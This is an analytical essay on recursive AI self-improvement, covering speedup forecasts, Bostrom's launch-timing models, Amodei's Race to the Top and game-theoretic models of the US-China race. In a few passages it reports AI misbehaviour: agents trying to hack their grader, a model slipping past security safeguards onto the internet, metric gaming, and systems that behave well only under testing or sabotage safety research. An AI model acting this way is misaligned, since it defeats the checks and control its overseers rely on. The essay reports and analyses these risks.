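The most direct attempt to measure the loop is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam. Naam concluded from current data that self-improvement would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". If r = 1 for a loop that just sustains itself, this estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. With β = 1, each doubling would then take nearly twice as long as the last. Naam still expects very rapid progress, wants better data, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

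Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes the arguments behind the number: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

That last argument is weaker now that METR has found faster progress at Anthropic, although one company's internal data may not represent the whole field. The argument from short tasks still describes today's AI accurately, since OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. But Amdahl's law makes it a poor guide to the future. In the example above, where AI works a hundred times as fast as people on 90 percent of the tasks, automating the rest would make the loop about twelve times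 stronger, which is more than enough to make up the shortfall Naam describes. Nobody knows whether real research is like that example, but the loop could be weak today and still become strong later.

The objection from diminishing returns is harder to answer. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that each unit of progress requires more resources than the last, even though progress has accelerated. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because r can still exceed 1 when β is positive, if λ is larger than β.

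Evidence from other sciences doesn't settle the size of β either. American productivity growth is lower than in the 1950s and 1960s, although research has expanded. Many economists think this is because discoveries have become harder to make, but *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter 2026) notes that the White House science office apparently blames problems at funding agencies and universities. If the office is right, estimates of β from the wider economy would be too high for an AI company.

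Davidson's older forecasts illustrate how wide the uncertainty is. He estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to *The AI explosion might never happen*.

Patel answers the skeptics by first pointing to mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research will progress similarly because computers can also check some of its results, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as the field made in the roughly six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

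Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't game. Patel answered that a real advance in learning shows up on many measures at once, including how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. But gaming is a real problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the scores used to accept a system's updates rose while its correctness on outside checks fell.

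The analogy is also weak because AI research usually takes more compute to check than a proof does. A computer can check most formal proofs with little compute, so an AI can fail thousands of times. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it. Small models take less compute to train, but results on them don't always carry over to large ones. Because compute is scarce, AI research may go more slowly than mathematics even if it is just as checkable.

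### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group had since moved its forecast dates later. On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, it moved them earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

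The main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the most bullish, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give superintelligence a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

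Their main reason is METR's estimate. From it they calculate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is about what one gets by crediting AI with 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9. That is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
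| Extending Anthropic's data on automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's speedup of research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simplified model | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's main model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speedup from automation, so they don't depend on r exceeding 1. They assume only that the recent pace will last another year or so. The feedback loop matters more for the next step, from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence. Davidson's model assumes the loop runs away, so the model can't be evidence that the loop will.

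The methods are also less independent than they look, because most rely on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speedup were only 1.3. If AI accounted for 80 percent of that gain, the speedup from AI would be 1.24, close to the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues use for May, and most of the November surprise would disappear.

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup of 1.7 by November. Keeping only the runs that match METR's figure means relying on a few unlikely runs of a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong. The group looked into the error but reached no firm conclusion about its cause.

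Their record is mixed, though to their credit they publish their misses. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on their quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. Their forecasts have also changed a good deal. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, they made their largest revision.

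Some people who take the danger seriously think the group's timelines have become too short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, by contrast, expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz also thinks anyone who had believed the companies' own statements should have updated their views months before METR's report.

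Skeptics have stronger objections. Smith, who is agnostic about an intelligence explosion, points out that outsiders have to guess how much of the METR assessment to believe. The rising costs that Garicano and Imas describe are a reason to doubt the simple extrapolations, which assume that the recent trend will continue.

These objections dispute the predicted dates more than the direction. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but rejects the inference that this will lead to a sudden explosion. METR's data cover too short a period to show whether he is wrong.

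## The case for moving fast: lives saved and safer AI through better AI

If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, a slowdown would delay whatever good it would do. Besides the fear of rivals, people give two main reasons not to wait. One is that people will die in the meantime whom superintelligence might have saved. The other is that stronger AI is the best tool for making AI safe, so slowing AI development would also slow safety work.

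### The argument from lives lost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he started out as a biologist, hoping to treat diseases that had affected his family. He moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a precise version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He is best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and he still thinks it might. But he compares the decision to build superintelligence to a heart patient's decision about risky surgery, not to Russian roulette. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, at a rate of 170,000 people a day.

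His simplest model has four premises:

1. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of 40 years left.
2. Aligned superintelligence would cure disease and aging. Everyone would then have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 per year, and would live another 1,400 years on average.
3. Launching superintelligence has some probability x of killing everyone immediately.
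4. The goal is to maximize the expected remaining years of people now alive, and a year counts the same whenever it comes.

If x is the chance that launching now kills everyone, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching gives people more years on average as long as x is below 97 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the second and fourth premises. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. If people valued each year 3 percent less than the one before, 1,400 years would be worth about 33 of today's years and 40 years would be worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk would be 44 percent.

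### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p₀ the initial risk, and r = −ln(1 − g). The best delay in years is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

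or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, so r is 0.105. The expression in square brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or about 2.68. Its natural logarithm is 0.987, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a best delay of 9.4 years. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best delay is only 8 months.

Rearranging the formula gives a simpler rule: launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever the starting risk. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, that threshold is 18.6 percent. Under this rule, someone who starts at 50 percent should wait 9.4 years and then launch with a nearly one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

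| Risk removed per year | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

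(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right cell, but his formula gives 31.4.)

The longest delays come when the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. Faster research removes the need for a long wait, while very slow research often reduces the risk too little to make waiting worthwhile.

The model probably overstates how many deaths a short wait would cause. It gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the early years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, using that death rate lowers the risk at which to launch from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk, the best delay grows from 8 months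 to about 11 years. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which seems wise given how much the death rate changes the result.

### When Bostrom favors slowing down

Some of Bostrom's own variations call for much longer delays. With the 3 percent discount rate, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years when the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes 1 percent a year. Effective anti-aging treatments from another source would also strengthen the case for waiting, because more people would live to see a later launch.

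Bostrom mainly argues for slowing down through a pause after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system and use its abilities in their work. In one scenario, they remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent. Each of these pauses ends exactly when the rate drops, so the results depend on rates that Bostrom assumed rather than measured.

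Bostrom would often speed up development before that point, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If such a system is five years away, the risk is 20 percent and research until then reduces that risk by only 5 percent a year, the best plan would be to get the system immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

He also lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ends. He does not recommend a particular policy.

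### Future generations, consent and whose lives count

Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who don't exist yet. To include them, we can replace each person's yearly chance of dying with humanity's yearly chance of going extinct from causes other than AI. Suppose that chance is 0.1 percent, and a successful launch would eliminate it. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, this takes 38 years instead of 9.4.

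Caring about future generations doesn't have to mean waiting forever. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

In the LessWrong discussion, one critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse this way of counting all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend far more on living citizens than on future generations. The critic agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

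In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to support the decision, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Answering a similar complaint, Bostrom said that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyze the tradeoffs. That defends the analysis, but the comparison to surgery still fails because a heart patient risks only his own life.

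People's interests also differ by age. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country already has roughly the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so in the model that person loses almost nothing by waiting for now. An 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should accept a launch risk of up to 48 percent if research removes 10 percent of that risk each year. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

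Bostrom thinks the objection that people over 70 have already had a full life confuses old age with the poor health that usually comes with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

### Using stronger AI to make AI safe

The second argument doesn't require anyone to live for 1,400 years. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system to work with. Amodei, who wants to slow down, nevertheless thinks AI will be "among our best tools for defending against AI that's built carelessly". To get from there to the conclusion that capability should come first, one needs four premises:

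1. Researchers learn more about safety from strong systems than from weak ones.
2. Strong systems can do much of the safety research themselves.
3. People can trust the results before they have solved alignment.
4. Stronger AI helps safety research more than it adds to the danger.

It is plausible that safety research reduces risk faster once an advanced AI system exists, and this matters a lot for when to pause. At the rates in Bostrom's scenarios, six weeks of research removes about 13 percent of the risk just after the system arrives, but only about 1 percent in the years before. The claim that AI can help with safety research has some support from the experiment in which Claude agents beat human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one.

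The third premise is much weaker. An AI doing safety research could make unintentional errors. The Claude agents' winning method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and in TasteVal, human experts were better than AI at telling real improvements from noise. People can catch such errors when they can check the work, such as an AI's report of a security hole, but they can't easily check whether a method will keep a more capable successor aligned when nobody is watching.

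A misaligned AI could also sabotage the research or hide its own faults. In July, OpenAI agents tried to hack the grader that was checking their work. Häggström points to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that current models are beginning to show the situational awareness they would need to hide their faults.

Safety tests may reveal less than one would hope, even when a system doesn't try to game them. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test 20 percent of the time. If the true risk is initially equally likely to be 10 or 20 percent, five passes in a row raise the probability that it is 10 percent from 50 percent to only 64 percent. The same five passes would almost rule out a risk of 80 percent, so tests like this can identify terrible systems but not certify good ones. A system that recognized the tests and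 behaved well only during them would pass every time.

Automated safety research can still be useful. People can give AI the work they know how to check and use models they understand fairly well to examine stronger ones. But this supports increasing capability only as fast as the checking improves, which is closer to controlled development than to a race.

The fourth premise depends partly on what companies use their models for, because a model that speeds up alignment research can also speed up work on its successor. Anthropic has been moving people as well as AI to safety work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company transferred dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards work, and is now moving more than 100 others. Evidently the company doesn't think its models can do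 that work alone yet.

### A company founded to close the loop

The startup Recursive Superintelligence aims to build AI that improves itself. Its launch announcement called this the "fastest path to superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Its founders want to automate AI research first and then extend the method to other sciences. One of them, Tim Rocktäschel, argues that knowledge is growing too fast for people to keep up with or synthesize.

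In May 2026 Recursive was four months old and had fewer than 30 employees and no product, but investors valued it at $4.65 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Its founders include Richard Socher and Yuandong Tian, a former research director at Meta. Recursive has a multi-year, $410 million infrastructure deal with Amazon's cloud business. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, Recursive describes its AI as running experiments on how to improve itself safely. This approach relies on all four premises, including the third.

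The chipmaker Nvidia is one of Recursive's investors. In September its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against slowing AI down at a San Francisco conference where Amodei had repeated his call for a slowdown. "Run as fast as you can," Huang said, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that everyone in the race needs, so Huang would be unlikely to favor slowing down.

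### The Race to the Top

Amodei has a different reason for staying at the frontier, which he calls the "Race to the Top." He argues that a careful company at the frontier shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition then pushes other companies to adopt them. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

One of Amodei's examples is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Published safety research and customers can have a similar effect.

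Amodei admits "a real tension here". A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is leading others in two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. He likes the hiring mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which could give other companies a false idea of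 what attracts people.

Under Bostrom's model, if safety research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, a company that brings superintelligence forward by a year must cut the risk by 10 percent through better practices to make up for the lost year of research. Nobody has measured either effect. Embedded evaluators are the best recent example in Amodei's favor. OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access on the same day Anthropic did, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps across the industry. It's harder to say how much Anthropic's lead has sped up its rivals, who had plenty of reasons to hurry anyway.

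On November 30, Anthropic gave up some of that lead by postponing pretraining of its next generation of models from November until at least January, to improve alignment and make the models harder to steal. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But Anthropic's pause comes before the next system exists, when waiting has much less benefit in his model.

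The delay is also hard to count as a success for the Race to the Top. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). So Anthropic was following OpenAI, whether or not it meant to.

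Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Anthropic's most visible critics wanted it to do more. Earlier in November, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters had called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the whole industry closer to self-improving AI. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had asserted, without argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

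## Why no company or country wants to slow down alone

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. The obvious objection to one company or country slowing down alone for that long is that its rivals would carry on, and whichever of them reached self-improving AI first would gain decisive power. If that rival was less careful, or answered to an authoritarian government, everyone would be worse off than if the one that slowed down had kept going.

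Anthropic applied this argument to itself in June. It wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it would only change who the front-runner is. It also wrote that it would expect to slow down, or stop for a while, if its closest competitors did the same and there were systems to verify that they had. This is an expectation rather than a promise, and it depends on verification systems that don't exist yet and on the consent of companies in several countries, so it commits Anthropic to little.

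Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors also discourage slowing down, since AI stocks fell after the chief executives' September statements. Martin's account fits long slowdowns better than short ones. OpenAI has paused some of its training without a deal, and Anthropic's shares rose when it postponed its next models, also without one.

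American officials argue against slowing down by pointing to China. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Vice President JD Vance warning that if America paused AI to work on safety, Americans could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

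### The payoff table

People often call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Some participants at an AI safety event in October 2026 rejected the comparison. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, was there, and in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) he worked out when the comparison holds.

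In his model, two players each decide whether to start RSI, by which he means something close to full RSI. A player who starts it gains 1, and the other gains nothing from that start. Every start also causes each player an expected harm, h, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be relative to the benefit of having RSI. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as RSI is good, a 7.5 percent chance of one makes h equal to 0.75.

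Suppose first that the harms add up, so that two starts are twice as dangerous as one. With h = 0.75, the payoffs are as follows, with ours before theirs:

| | They start RSI | They withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| We start RSI | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| We withhold it | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If the other side starts building self-improving AI, our payoff is −0.5 if we start too and −0.75 if we withhold. If they withhold, our payoff is 0.25 if we start and 0 if we withhold. Starting gives us the higher payoff either way, and the same is true for them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because we both end up with −0.5 when we could have had 0 if we both withheld.

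Whether the players face a dilemma depends on h. At h = 0.25, both sides gain 0.5 from racing, so there is no dilemma. At h = 1.5, starting RSI hurts the player who starts it, whatever the other player does, so neither should start it.

Now suppose that self-improving AI either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. A second start then adds no danger. With h = 1.5, the table becomes:

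| | They start RSI | They withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| We start RSI | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| We withhold it | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If one side holds back, the other should too, because holding back scores 0 and starting scores −0.5. If one side starts, the danger exists anyway, so the other might as well take the benefit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because each side prefers to match what the other does.

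Conitzer compares AI developers to two tenants in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and one lit candle could burn down the whole building. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but if the neighbor is lighting them anyway, going without doesn't save the house. He thinks tenants would get into this situation mainly through habit, because they had always lit tiny candles safely until one day the shop sold only huge ones. AI developers may similarly be pushing ahead out of a habit they formed with weaker systems.

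### Which beliefs change the game

Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these two extremes. To extend the model to cases in between, let k be the fraction of a second start's harm that adds to the harm from the first, so that k is 1 if the harms add up fully and 0 if they don't add up at all. Starting RSI against a rival who withholds is worthwhile only if h is below 1. Starting it against a rival who has already started is worthwhile if h is below 1/k.

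| | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain from racing | h below 0.5 | h below 0.67 | h below 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | Never |
| Stag hunt | Never | 1 to 2 | Above 1 |
| Withhold whatever the rival does | Above 1 | Above 2 | Never |

Two sides face a prisoner's dilemma only if they think the danger is moderate. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has to be dangerous enough that it does more harm than good if both sides start it, but safe enough that starting it alone is still worthwhile. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as RSI is good, and puts its chance above 10 percent, is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would expect even starting alone to do more harm than good.

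The value of k is high if the main risk is that one company makes a careless mistake, because a second company adds another chance of a mistake. If the main risk is instead that nobody knows how to align such a system, both companies would fail for the same reason, so k is low.

In a stag hunt, the decision depends on trust. In the second table, starting gives us −0.5 whatever they do, while withholding gives 0 if they also withhold and −1.5 if they start. We should therefore withhold as long as the chance that they start is below one third. This is why verification matters so much to people who favor an agreement.

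Conitzer leaves out the fear of being beaten, which is central to the argument from rivals. Suppose that withholding while the other side starts lowers our payoff by a further 1, because the rival then dominates us. In the second table, our payoff in that case falls from −1.5 to −2.5, so we should withhold only if the chance that they start is below one fifth. If the harms add up fully and h is 1.5, the same fear turns a game in which nobody should start into a stag hunt. But it gives us no reason to start if the rival is holding back, because those payoffs haven't changed. Only a wish to dominate the rival would give us a reason, by raising our payoff from starting alone.

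One side's optimism can be enough to cause a race. If the other side believes h is only 0.5, it will start whatever we do. In the second table, we should then start too, even if we believe h is 1.5. Beijing therefore has reason to care whether the US president really thinks the danger is a hoax.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, a paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that racing toward superintelligence is not always a state's dominant strategy and that a moratorium can serve the state's own interest under certain conditions. The paper treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

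### Conitzer's doubt about predicting the outcome

The tables show what follows from a belief about h, but Conitzer doubts that anyone has a sound way to form that belief. At the October event organized by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, his working group had to list the conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI. One suggestion, which he doesn't think was a joke, was to make sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

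Conitzer concluded that people were imagining different outcomes. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) might stall. If it took off, it might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still works mostly through computers. It might instead produce AI that runs factories and robots on its own but reasons in ways people can follow. Or the AI might think in concepts that people can't grasp, so that asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer isn't sure how anyone could argue that one of these outcomes is more likely than another.

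This casts doubt on any precise value of h, but the tables are still useful because the main question is only whether h is above or below 1. Someone who thinks h is equally likely to be 0.25 or 5 has an average of about 2.6 and should not start RSI alone. Uncertainty is a reason for restraint if the possible harms are much larger than the possible benefits. Someone with Bostrom's hopes for curing aging would put the benefits far higher and might reach the opposite conclusion.

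In the model, RSI is also a button that a developer either presses or doesn't, which Conitzer admits is mostly a convenient abstraction. Real developers can slow down a little, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. Restraint is therefore less risky to try than it appears in the tables, as long as the other side can't get far ahead before anyone notices.

### Would China carry on at the same speed?

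China has capable developers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it claimed was comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model, but cited a joint US and UK government assessment as evidence against Moonshot's claim.

A halt in America would not stop Chinese companies, but it might slow them down, because they learn a lot from American models. They do this partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic says that Chinese rivals are quickly closing the gap by distilling its models without permission, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

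*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These figures imply that Chinese labs would move at between a third and two thirds of their present speed if they had no new American models and algorithms to copy. If they moved at half speed, the United States could also slow to half speed without losing its lead.

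Lifland and colleagues would use that room to make AI safer, and would speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. They also point out that American companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. If a company races to superhuman AI, China may therefore get it too, and a company that slows down while improving its security could end up with a larger lead.

The estimate of a year is a judgment rather than a measurement. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, goes further and claims that only one country can produce a frontier model. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say the important question is how large the gap would be if America slowed down. Answering it would require separating what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, talent and data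 from what they get through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it probably matters a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic suggests that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation of American models and evasion of its chip export controls. That lead would let American labs slow down for longer. But Chinese labs that no longer relied on American models would also be less affected by an American slowdown, so the United States couldn't get the full benefit of both the longer lead and that reliance.

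Chips may provide a more durable advantage. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, more chips mean more researchers, so the side with more compute could make up lost time quickly. Parrack also considers the case where China pools its compute and the United States can't. If four American companies held equal shares, each would have only 2.25 times as much compute as the single Chinese project. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed.

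It is less clear whether China is racing toward the same thing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models a year or two behind America's but putting them into robots, drones and weapons faster. The post infers that China's leaders don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence, because otherwise they would worry more about the gap. This is an outsider's guess based on their behavior, and they can change their minds. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* similarly finds evidence that the American story of a race misrepresents China's priorities.

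Some critics, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, still think pacing would help Beijing. They have a point about a long American halt, which would erase the US lead in a year even by the AI Futures Project's figures. Their case against a partial or temporary slowdown is much weaker.

### What a lead is worth

How much power a lead brings depends on how fast AI is improving. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a developer with a six-month lead has software twice as efficient as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the software 64 times as efficient. So the claim that the leader gains decisive power relies heavily on something like an intelligence explosion.

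Even a 64-fold gain in software would not obviously produce a 64-fold gain in power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances would still matter. Anthropic's June essay supports this point, since it says that achieving RSI would not by itself immediately change industrial production or how societies organize.

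Bauschard also sees a contradiction in assuming that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all those other factors.

### Is it worse if a rival wins?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." In a reply, the Future of Life Institute did not dispute that the stakes are high, but said that a race makes sense only if somebody can win it, and that nobody wins if developers lose control of their AI.

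The risks of an AI takeover and of losing to China can be weighed in one calculation. To illustrate their proposals, Lifland and colleagues suppose that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent if America stayed ahead. If racing were certain to keep America ahead, someone who considers a Chinese victory just as bad as an AI takeover would give racing a 25 percent chance of a good outcome. Slowing down would have a 60 percent chance if America stayed ahead and none if it lost the race. This person should therefore slow down unless doing so would make America lose more than 58 percent of the time.

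Racing can be the better choice if the risk of takeover is much smaller. For example, if racing carried a 10 percent chance of takeover and slowing down halved it, a 6 percent chance of losing to China would be enough to justify racing. Hegseth's position therefore makes sense for someone who thinks alignment is mostly under control, but it would be reckless for someone who accepts Lifland and colleagues' example numbers, even if that person shares his view of China.

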